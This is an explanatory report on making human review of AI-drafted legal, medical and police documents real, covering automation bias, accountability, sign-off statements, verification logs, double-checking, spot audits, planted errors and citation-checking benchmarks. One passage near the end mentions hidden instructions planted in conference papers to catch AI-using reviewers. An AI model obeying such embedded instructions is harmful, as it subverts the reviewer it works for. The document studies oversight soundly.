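It is uncertain how far results from pictures apply to prose. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, tested something closer to office work. They gave people 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with cyberattacks hidden in 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Spotting a malicious email, like spotting a wrong dose or an overstated claim in an AI draft, depends partly on noticing that something is odd.

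Looking up a citation is different. A reviewer who searches a database for every case name will find a fabricated one, however rare it is, because the database shows whether the case exists. Rarity instead affects whether the reviewer looks anything up. After 300 citations that all turned out to be real, the 301st may not seem worth checking. A rule that requires the lookup protects against this better than one that requires careful reading.

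### Does accountability make people check?

The usual remedy is to hold people accountable for their work, and some experiments support it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used the flight simulation again and told some students that they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have this effect. Holding reviewers accountable for the number of documents they clear therefore probably won't improve their checking.

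*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result for 52 students who identified targets with a computer's help. They made more mistakes when the computer was right 60% of the time than when it was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who had been made accountable.

The results for working professionals are weaker. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that imposed accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did double-check the automation more often, but feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Imposing accountability may have added little because professional pilots already feel answerable for a flight,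 and the same could be true of doctors.

In a 2019 master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability with automation. In both, the experimenter was present as an authority figure, whereas a reviewer in an office usually signs alone. Wilkins also cites a broader review of the psychology of accountability, which found that accountability works best when people learn, before making a decision, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know.

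Few sign-off rules meet those conditions. A signature makes someone answerable in principle, but if nobody ever asks how they did the check, they have no reason to prepare an explanation. Judge Cronan's demand for a detailed account of the steps comes closer to meeting the conditions.

### Does signing a statement change behaviour?

Certification rules also rest on the idea that people behave more honestly when they sign their name to a promise. The best-known evidence that moving the signature to the top of a form strengthens this effect was *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, a 2012 *PNAS* paper by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman. It reported two laboratory experiments in which people who signed an honesty statement before filling in a form cheated less than people who signed at the bottom. It also reported a field study in which a car insurer's customers who signed at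 the top declared more miles driven, which would have raised their premiums.

In 2020 the same five researchers, with Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* in the same journal. They found no effect in five variations on the original experiments, with 4,559 participants, or in one close repetition with 1,235. In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, showed that the insurance data were fabricated. *PNAS* retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

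So courts and journals have no good reason to think that moving a certificate to the top of a form will help. The failed replication mainly compared positions on the page, so it leaves open whether signing is better than not signing. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld et al., 2024) tested that more directly, with 21,506 British and American participants playing a game in which they could make money by evading tax. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths, and others took none. Ten of the oaths significantly raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, while the other eleven made no clear difference.

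That is better evidence that a promise can work, depending on its wording. But declaring income honestly takes no more effort than lying about it, whereas reading 40 cases takes hours. A lawyer who means to keep the promise can still run out of time, and one who has skimmed the cases may believe that this counts as a review.

### What a rule does when it catches nothing

A review rule can be worth having even if it never helps catch errors, because it settles in advance who is responsible for them. Without one, a lawyer can blame the chatbot, the junior or the colleague who drafted the section. Rule 11 makes that difficult. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court wrote that the rule's purpose was to impress on signers their "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for the filing. The court in Alabama could therefore hold both Butler Snow's junior lawyer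 and his supervisor responsible without deciding how much the junior should have trusted the supervisor.

Review requirements also give people harmed by an unchecked decision a basis for a legal claim. The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth rely on promises in their insurance plans that doctors or clinical staff would make the decisions. Without those promises, the patients would have to show that a particular denial was wrong, which is much harder for someone who has never seen the insurer's reasoning. Clear rules also make punishment fairer. If a lawyer certified a check that never happened, a court can fine the lawyer without working out what a reasonable lawyer knew about chatbots at the time.

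A duty to review can also discourage careless use. The primary care clinicians at Ohio State who voted against adopting AI drafts did so because reviewing them properly was too much work. If the drafts needed that much checking, rejecting them was a sensible result of the rule, but counting the errors clinicians caught would miss it. How much a penalty discourages less careful people depends on both its size and the chance of getting caught.

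Green's objection still applies to a rule that puts the whole burden on the frontline signer. A named signer is easy to blame, and punishing a doctor who had 20 seconds per message would be unjust and would not fix the workload. Holding the signer responsible is much easier to defend when they chose to use the AI tool, had the sources, and could have refused to sign. Most of the lawyers in the sanctions cases met all three conditions, but a hospital doctor or benefits official may meet only one or two.

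Rule-makers can also extend responsibility beyond the person who signs. In *Pavelic*, the Supreme Court read Rule 11 as allowing sanctions only against the individual signer. The rule changed in 1993, and a law firm is now normally jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations. A firm that might have to pay has a reason to ask whether its lawyers had time to read the cases.

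## Do verification logs and second reviewers make checking real?

A signature shows who is responsible for a document, but not what that person checked. Organisations can try to address this with a verification log, in which reviewers record, as they work, what they checked, against which source, and when. They can also require four-eyes review, in which a second person must check or approve the first person's work.

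### One citation, logged

Suppose an AI-drafted brief states that Rule 11 makes the person who signs a filing personally responsible for it, and cites *Pavelic & LeFlore*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision. The case is real, but the brief, the checker and the times in this log are invented.

| Entry | What the checker writes | Can someone write it without opening the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Page 4: Rule 11 makes the signer personally responsible | Yes, by copying the draft |
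| Source opened | 493 U.S. 120 (1989), in the official reports | Yes, by copying the draft |
| Supporting passage | Page 126: "bring home to the individual signer his personal, nondelegable responsibility" | Not easily |
| Later changes | Rule amended in 1993, so firms normally share liability; the claim still holds | Not easily |
| Checker | R. Osei | Yes |
| Time | 14 May, 10:42 to 10:51 | Yes, unless software records it |

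A log that requires checkers to copy a passage from each cited case is much harder to fake than a single box marked "citations checked", which takes a second to tick and covers every case in the brief. A checker could ask a chatbot for the passage, but anyone who opened the cited page would discover an invented one within a minute, and the checker's name would be beside it in the log. Copying the passage also exposes misquotations and wrong page numbers.

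A careless checker could still fill in a log by copying a sentence in which the court only summarises the losing side's argument. A log of the claims in a draft also doesn't show what the draft left out, such as the question about pregnancy missing from the AI's reply to a patient with nausea.

### What courts ask lawyers to keep

Among the orders Yeary surveyed, Judge Cronan's comes closest to requiring a log, because filers must describe their verification steps in detail. But a lawyer can write that description after finishing the brief and cover forty citations in one paragraph. Judges Blumenfeld and Hwang in the Central District of California require filers to certify that they reviewed the source material. Rereading the draft doesn't meet that requirement, but the certification doesn't record which passages anyone read.

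Judges Kang and Martínez-Olguín advise lawyers to keep their prompts, according to Law360. Prompts record what a lawyer asked the AI, but not whether the lawyer read the cases in its answer. They are more useful for tracing how an error arose, which is difficult when a lawyer can't remember which tool he used, as happened with Michael Sanders in New York.

### Police reports that AI drafts

Axon sells police body cameras and Draft One, a tool that uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn a camera's audio into a draft police report. The officer edits the draft and types their name under a statement. The default statement is that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it is accurate and are willing to testify to that.

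In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. EFF (2025) found that Draft One saved neither the AI's first draft nor any edited version. Its logs showed when an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed. An Axon product manager said this was by design, because keeping drafts would "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that officers who type their own reports don't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, so the AI's version and the officer's version are separate records.

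EFF opposes any police use of AI to write reports, but its main criticism of Draft One rests on Axon's own account of the product. EFF also found that police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list which of their reports came from Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 Draft One reports from about four months by searching for the disclosure it requires in each one. A disclosure rule therefore lets an auditor find the reports that need checking.

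California has since required more. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, making California the first state to require police to disclose AI use in their reports, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The law's text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires officers to sign that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. Their agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies at least who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

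Axon has also changed the product. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a setting, planned for December 2025, that keeps first drafts. The setting is available only in the United States and is off by default. Draft One still doesn't save the versions an officer edits, but administrators can now get a report of its use across the agency.

| Record or safeguard | What it shows | What it leaves open |
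|---|---|---|
| Draft One's audit trail | Who requested a draft, from which recording, and when they signed | Whether the officer replayed the recording |
| First draft | Which words the AI wrote and which the officer changed | Why the officer changed them |
| Minimum change, an optional setting | That the officer altered between 10% and 40% of the words | Whether those words were wrong |
| Obvious errors, an optional setting | That the officer removed absurd sentences, such as one about a spy ring of squirrels | Whether the officer noticed believable errors |

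Moving words around counts towards the minimum change, so an officer can meet it by rearranging sentences. An officer whose draft is already accurate has to alter correct text to meet the minimum. Officers can also copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the software asks for a signature.

The first draft is the most valuable of these records because someone with the recording can use it to measure the review. If the draft contains five errors and the signed report still contains two of them, the officer missed 40%. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, describe an error that only a comparison with the recording would expose. Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the recording she said there had been no threats. Police in Australia caught the mistake while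 testing the tool on an old case. A verification log would have required the officer to note the minute when she reported a threat, and the recording contained no such minute. Neither Draft One nor the Californian law requires such a note.

A court in Arizona has found a signed statement insufficient. In November 2026, police in Gilbert arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance, and the officer's report ended with most of Axon's standard statement. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that Commissioner Daniel Fenzel found probable cause for two lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed. He rejected the felony charge for other reasons. The same month, he released a drunk-driving suspect after an officer used a different AI tool, Truleo, and did not include the original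 account that the AI had used to produce the report. Gilbert police know of no other commissioner in the county who has raised this concern.

The county attorney's office had already sent police agencies a sample disclosure stating that AI helped the officer only with things like grammar and organisation. An officer who used Draft One could hardly sign that truthfully, because the software takes its facts from the recording. Attaching the first draft would answer Fenzel's question more directly than a longer statement would.

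Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for police chiefs in Massachusetts, told a 2026 conference that agencies should be ready to prove how a report was created and whether anyone reviewed it. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* also reports his warning that officers may check the first few drafts closely, then relax after dozens that seem accurate.

### What logs cost

Keeping a log takes less time than the checking it records. If each entry took a minute (an invented figure), logging the twenty references in the planning office's flood report would take 20 minutes. Reading the sources takes far longer, but the verification rule already required that. If the log adds several hours to an analyst's work, the analyst probably wasn't reading the sources before.

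How much a log threatens confidentiality depends on what it contains. Prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, which is why Maura Grossman objects to keeping them. A list of public court decisions and page numbers reveals much less, though it could show which points worried the lawyer. A journalist's log may identify a confidential source. In criminal cases, defence lawyers want the disclosure that Axon wanted to spare its customers. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, quoted in a California Senate press release, argued for an audit trail because police narratives too often "become the default truth" even when they contain errors.

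The biggest weakness of verification logs is that people can fill them in afterwards. A log completed from memory on the day of filing is just a more detailed certification. Software timestamps make this easier to spot, because twenty entries made within four minutes leave 12 seconds for each. Draft One's audit trail allows a similar test. A 400-word draft takes about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so an officer who signed 30 seconds after receiving it didn't read it all. A long gap proves much less, since the officer may have been doing something else.

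### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Each faulty draft in the primary care study got past 65% to 75% of the doctors, so suppose a reviewer misses 70% of errors. The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how many of those missed errors that person catches.

share of errors that pass both = first reviewer's miss rate × second reviewer's miss rate on the errors that remain

| How the second reviewer works | Share missed of the 70 errors that remain | Errors out of 100 that pass both |
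|---|---|---|
| Independently, and just as well as the first | 70% | 49 |
| Partly relying on the first | 85% | About 60 |
| Trusting the first completely | 100% | 70 |

Even two reviewers who never speak to each other may let through more than 49 errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose every reviewer misses the same 50 of the 100 errors, perhaps because spotting them takes knowledge nobody in the office has, and misses each of the others 40% of the time. Each reviewer still misses 70% of the errors, but the pair lets through 50 + (50 × 0.4 × 0.4), or 58.

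A second reviewer can also make the first less careful. If two independent reviewers each miss 84% of errors because they expect the other to catch them, about 71% get past both, slightly more than if one person reviewed alone and missed 70%.

### Double-checking on children's wards

Hospitals have used four-eyes review, in which two nurses check a medicine before giving it to a patient, for decades. The best field evidence comes from a children's hospital in Sydney, where researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in 2016. Hospital policy required an independent second check for 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse had to verify the order, the dose and the calculation without hearing details from the first, so that one nurse's mistake would not influence the other.

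| What happened when the policy required a check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two nurses checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| Two nurses checked, but one gave the other details such as the drug's name | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| The check was incomplete or absent | 231 | 6.5% |

Counting only whether a second nurse had completed a check would have given a compliance rate of 93.5%, but nurses followed the policy for one dose in a hundred. They had a step-by-step description and a flow chart of the procedure, and they knew that observers were present. Judge Wingate's new rule also asks a second clerk to review drafts "independently", but his letter gives less detail about how to do it.

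Observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 without one. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so many errors were minor. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a second check, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Because only 231 doses lacked a full check, the study could have missed a modest benefit. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work.

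Double-checking was optional for another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines, and nurses chose to do it for 416. These doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 when one nurse checked alone, a difference that was significant after adjustment. People may check better when they have decided that a dose needs it. But nurses were more likely to ask for a second check when they weren't doing something else, and the adjustment may not have accounted for other differences of this kind.

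Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time on average. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nursing a day.

Other studies do little to settle the question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses double-checked. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from non-independent ones.

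Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip these checks or do them badly. Interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms, having no colleague free, and believing the check was unnecessary all contributed. They also note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. Similarly, William Cranford at Butler Snow did not check the citations his supervisor added. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that reminders, training with feedback, and barcode audits improve adherence, but few good evaluations. They warn that a documented second check isn't necessarily independent.

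### What happens when the second check is independent

Researchers can make nurses check independently in a simulation. In a trial with results published in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines that contained planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in independent pairs. Nurses alone detected 66.3% of the errors and pairs detected 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been statistically independent, pairs would have detected about 89% (1 − 0.337 × 0.337), so the second nurse added only about half the expected gain.

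Only experienced nurses benefited, with their detection rate rising from 63.2% of errors alone to 82.5% with an independent second check. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 73.0% alone and 67.0% with the second check, a difference that could be due to chance. These junior nurses also found fewer errors as the first of two checkers than they did alone, which the researchers took as evidence of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Independent checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

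In an earlier and smaller simulation, only 7 of 21 pairs assigned to double-check caught the planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs assigned to single-check. In Linda Skitka's flight simulation, pairs of students did no better than students working alone.

### How far this applies to AI text

When a nurse checks a syringe against a written order, each item on the checklist has a clear answer. Checking whether a cited case exists or a quotation matches a recording is similar. But two careful reviewers might disagree about whether a report omits an important study or exaggerates a finding.

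Independent checks should be easier to arrange for text than for medicines, because two reviewers can read the same draft separately, whereas two nurses have to meet beside the medicine while a patient waits. An organisation could withhold the first reviewer's comments until the second has finished. But people reviewing the output of a good AI tool may find far fewer mistakes than the Sydney observers did, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

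### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two human reviewers in one situation, remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies people by comparing faces on a camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses, so it may not apply in some of the cases where a mistake would do the most damage.

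Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the results. The Act's recitals add that one of them may be the person operating the system, and that automatically logging their separate verifications could be enough. The Act doesn't require either person to record which features they compared, or to decide before learning the other's answer. The rule will apply from December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for this group of high-risk systems.

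Requiring two confirmations reduces wrongful identifications but also rejects more correct ones. Suppose each person confirms 30% of false matches and 90% of true ones. If they decide independently, together they confirm 9% of the false matches and 81% of the true ones. If the second person always agrees with the first, the figures stay at 30% and 90%.

### Which features does the evidence favour?

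The strongest evidence is for independent checks, although it comes from nurses. Pairs of nurses who checked independently found more errors than nurses checking alone, at least among experienced staff. At the Sydney hospital, a required second check in which nurses shared information had no clear benefit. Neither study compared the two kinds of double-check directly, so the case for hiding the first reviewer's verdict depends partly on the arithmetic.

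Reviewers also need access to the sources, although Skitka's flight simulations showed that access isn't enough. Reviewers who have to log the supporting passage must open the source to find it, which is a good reason to prefer a log to a checklist. But researchers don't seem to have tested whether people who keep such a log catch more errors in AI text than people who sign a form, or whether two independent reviewers catch more errors than one reviewer does.

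If the two reviewers keep separate logs, an organisation can also estimate how many errors both missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with six on both lists.

estimated total errors = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The first reviewer caught six of the ten errors the second reviewer found, which suggests a miss rate of 40%. Together they found 16 different errors, so about four probably remain. That estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find. It is meaningless if the second reviewer has seen the first one's list, because the overlap then shows only that they agreed.

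Many organisations can't spare two reviewers. A lawyer who works alone can still keep a log, but has less reason to keep it honestly if nobody else will read it.

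## How do spot audits and planted errors work?

A verification log shows what a reviewer claims to have checked. An organisation can test that claim with a spot audit, in which someone other than the reviewer later rechecks a random sample of approved work. It can also plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewers catch.

### How many documents to sample

If a share p of approved documents is faulty, an auditor who picks one at random has a 1 − p chance of getting a sound one. The chance that n documents are all sound is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so:

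chance of finding at least one faulty document = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Documents sampled (n) | If 2% are faulty | If 10% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 50 | 64% | 99.5% |
| 150 | 95% | Almost 100% |

The sample size an audit needs hardly depends on the total number of documents, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. A firm that approves 100,000 documents a year needs about the same size sample as one that approves 5,000.

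An auditor who finds nothing wrong can use the same formula in reverse. If 2% of documents were faulty, a clean sample of 150 would turn up only about one time in 20. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives a simple rule:

highest plausible fault rate after n clean documents ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an auditor finds no faults in 150 documents, the true fault rate is probably below about 2%. With 50 documents, the limit rises to about 6%. These estimates assume that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor misses 30% of them, the rate after 150 documents with no faults found is probably below about 2.9%.

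An overall rate can also hide one bad reviewer. Suppose ten people approve equal numbers of documents and 2% of the total are faulty. All ten may miss an occasional error, or one may be signing without reading and have approved all the faulty documents, which would be a fifth of that person's total. If the auditor takes 15 documents from each reviewer, about three of the careless reviewer's should be faulty.

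An audit of this kind finds errors but doesn't show whether anyone checked the document, because one that nobody read will pass if the AI got everything right.

### When skipping the check stops paying

Audits can also change what reviewers do beforehand. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, traces the idea that the right mix of monitoring and punishment can control corruption at least as far back as a 1974 paper by Becker and Stigler. Applied to review, it says that skipping a check does not pay when:

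audit probability × detection probability × penalty > cost of checking

Suppose a check costs $200 of a lawyer's time, the penalty for skipping it is $5,000, and an audit exposes a skipped check 80% of the time. The expected penalty for skipping is then $4,000 times the audit rate, which equals $200 at a rate of 5%. Above that rate, doing the check is cheaper than skipping it.

The result depends heavily on what the auditor can detect. In this table, the penalty and the cost of checking stay the same. The last two rows assume that one draft in ten contains an error and that auditors find 80% of the errors that remain.

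| What the auditor penalises | Extra chance of a penalty, if audited, from skipping the check | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| The skipped check itself, because the log lacks the supporting passages | 80% | 5% |
| Errors left in the document, when a proper check removes all of them | 8% | 50% |
| Errors left in the document, when a proper check removes 30% of them | 2.4% | No rate is high enough |

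In the last row, the expected penalty for skipping a $200 check is only $120, even if every document is audited. This row is plausible, since the primary care doctors in Biro's study caught only about a third of the faulty drafts. Penalising missed errors can also be unfair in this case, because most of the penalties would fall on people who had checked.

The formula assumes that reviewers know they are skipping a check and weigh the consequences. But many reviewers who approve a faulty draft have made an honest mistake or are overconfident. Three-quarters of the doctors in Biro's study thought the AI drafts were safe to use, and a larger fine would not have made them doubt it. The formula also leaves out conscience and reputation, which lead many people to check even without audits. And reviewers act on the audit rate they believe in, so audits deter only people who know about them.

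### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Olken tested the effect of audits in 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. After the programme had allocated the money but before construction began, he told some villages, chosen at random, that the government's audit agency would definitely audit them. The others faced the usual chance of an audit, about 4%.

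To find out how much money went missing, engineers dug ten core samples from each road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the road contained. The team also surveyed local prices and wages, and built four short test roads to learn how much material normally gets lost. Olken then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village had reported spending.

About 27.7% of reported spending on the main road items was missing in villages that did not expect an audit, and 19.2% in those that did. Olken puts the overall effect at about eight percentage points, although one version of his analysis gives an estimate of only 4.8 points, which is not statistically significant. The working paper, also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reports that the reduction was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

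The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits took place, and villages already audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first audit.

Yet almost 20% of spending still went missing in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but mostly in the paperwork, such as a badly kept expenditure ledger (50%) or insufficient receipts (17%). Such findings rarely prove theft, so although the audit probability in the formula was 100%, detection and punishment were still weak. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. Olken estimates that only about 6% went missing there.

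In the audited villages, project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine. Reviewers of AI drafts might respond similarly. If auditors only look up citations, a reviewer short of time may check that each case exists and stop asking whether the argument is sound.

Olken also tested monitoring by the public. Sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money raised attendance by about 40%, but had no significant effect on the total that went missing. The invitations did reduce missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch. When courts and newsrooms leave error-finding to opposing parties and readers, those outsiders may likewise check mainly what affects them.

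The officials were stealing, whereas most people who skip a check are busy or too trusting, so the effect may not be the same size for them. Announcing the audit in advance probably matters in both cases, because people can respond only to an audit they expect.

### Rechecking the checkers in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is closer to the problem of nominal review, because the people being checked were themselves inspectors. Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who is supposed to measure their emissions three times a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. They conclude that auditors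 often did not take all the measurements. Under this system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit.

For about half of the 473 factories in the study, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
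- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were also less likely to make false reports under the new one, so the difference was not just because more honest people joined it. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites.

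Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much the random rechecks achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that rechecks would give weak incentives if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. The same concern applies to organisations that hire outsiders to check their work. Butler Snow chose and paid the law firm that rechecked its filings, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. But a firm whose findings go to a federal judge has much more to lose from a false report.

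### What planted errors can measure

A spot audit depends on the auditor finding errors that the reviewer missed. Planted errors avoid this problem because the organisation already knows where they are. If it plants 20 errors and reviewers catch 14, their miss rate is 30%. With so few errors, the true rate could be from about 15% to 52%, which is too wide a range for judging one person.

The miss rate also gives an estimate of the real errors that got through:

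real errors missed ≈ real errors found × miss rate ÷ (1 − miss rate)

If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and find 35 real ones, they probably missed another 15 real errors (35 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7). This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

The best-known use of planted errors is in airport security. Software on some X-ray machines occasionally inserts a false image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a passenger's real bag. A screener who flags it learns that it was a test, and the system records hits and misses. Airports can't keep such a record for real weapons, because nobody knows how many get past screeners. The false images also make threats appear more common, which should help, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. It is harder to establish whether the images help screeners find more real weapons.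 Someone who sees the same set for years may learn to recognise those images and still miss an unfamiliar device, so a high score is better evidence of attention than of skill.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe used much the same method when they added known cancers to radiologists' ordinary work.

The clearest results on AI drafts come from simulations such as Biro's. Axon's police report tool can insert absurd sentences into a draft. These show whether an officer has glanced at the page, but not whether the officer has compared it with the recording. A planted error such as a wrong time or a changed threat would test that, but it would do far more harm if it stayed in the report.

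No hospital, court or newsroom seems to have published results from planting believable errors in live AI drafts. A planted error could be released by mistake. Judge Wingate's faulty order reached the public docket before anyone had reviewed it, and a planted error in that draft would have gone out too. Software could keep a list of planted errors and block release until every one is gone, but somebody must make sure that no one can bypass it. A safer method is to mix in entirely fake drafts, such as a reply to an invented patient, so that no planted error can reach a real one. But reviewers may recognise these drafts, and checking them takes time away from real work.

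Planted errors can also damage trust. When the organisers of an AI conference hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used AI, one reviewer at first blamed a paper's authors and rejected the paper because of it. An employer can reduce resentment by telling reviewers beforehand that some drafts will contain planted errors. The test can still work as long as nobody knows which drafts, and the warning may even make people more careful, as the announced audits did in Java. Using the results mainly to adjust workloads and training would also help. Staff who expect punishment may warn each other about the planted errors, which would make the miss rate look lower than it is.

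### Software that checks filings on arrival

Courts have mostly tried to deter invented citations by raising the penalty, and one federal judge complained that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Courts could instead run every filing through software, which would raise the audit probability to 100%.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI tools, to find out how well this would work. It contains 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of those texts. The other 300 are statements that AI models wrote about what real cases decided. They checked these by hand and found only 42 correct. In all, 1,107 of the benchmark's 4,499 citations are wrong.

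They then gave five models access to CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and to web search, and tested them on 390 of the texts. They also tested Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, running the company's Opus 4.8 model.

| Type of error | Does looking up the citation expose it? | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Yes | 100% | 93.5% |
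| The citation belongs to a different case | Yes | 100% | 83.8% |
| The quotation is altered | No | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not support the point | No | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| The page number is wrong | No | 52.8% | 3.6% |

GPT-5 found 84.4% of all the errors with search tools and 58.2% without them. The researchers' blog article on the same benchmark gives 82.8% overall and only 18.2% for page numbers, so the scores seem to vary between versions of the test.

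GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code, which found fewer of the errors (62.8%). The usual combined score, F1, is twice the product of these two percentages divided by their sum. Claude Code scored higher on F1, with 68.8% to GPT-5's 55.0%.

A court would care more about how many false alarms an honest brief would set off. If the 390 texts contain the same mix of citations as the full set, GPT-5 raised about four false alarms for every ten correct citations, and Claude Code fewer than one. On a sound brief with 40 citations, GPT-5 would then raise about 16 false alarms and Claude Code two or three. These estimates are rough, but with this many false alarms a clerk would have to check each flag before accusing anyone.

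Many false alarms involved real cases missing from CourtListener, the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, flagged 65.9% of these as false. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it often looked for other evidence, such as a later opinion citing the same case. A simple program that treats every failed look-up as a made-up citation would flag all 132.

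GPT-5 also found more than ten typing errors that the lawyers who wrote the original briefs had missed, including a volume number typed as 216 instead of 276.

The benchmark may make the task look easier than it is. Its texts have a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per text, and for more than a third of the errors it missed, it reached the 30-step limit before it finished checking. Newer models have replaced those tested and may do better.

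### A real case that does not support the point

Looking up a citation cannot reveal that a real case was cited for something it did not decide. Demir tested how well models recognise this mismatch. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a court opinion that cited a case, with the description of what the case held removed. The model had to choose the right description from five. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was a sixth option, "none of these".

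Six models of the kind behind chatbots still picked one of the wrong descriptions in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions, instead of reporting that none was right. The test is harder than an ordinary citation check because the models saw only the citing passage and not the cited opinion, which a careful reviewer would open.

Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with a "decision model", which gives a probability for each option and writes no text, and accepted an answer only when both agreed. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the correct description was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added only about 1% to the cost, so the main added expense is the extra human review.

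### The Princeton proposals for courts

On a Princeton University blog, Liu and colleagues recommend that courts consider screening documents for false citations at or before filing. Clerks could then spend less time hunting for nonexistent cases and more time helping people without lawyers. Liu and colleagues also want courts' guidance for people without lawyers to explain that AI invents cases, what the penalties are and how to check a citation.

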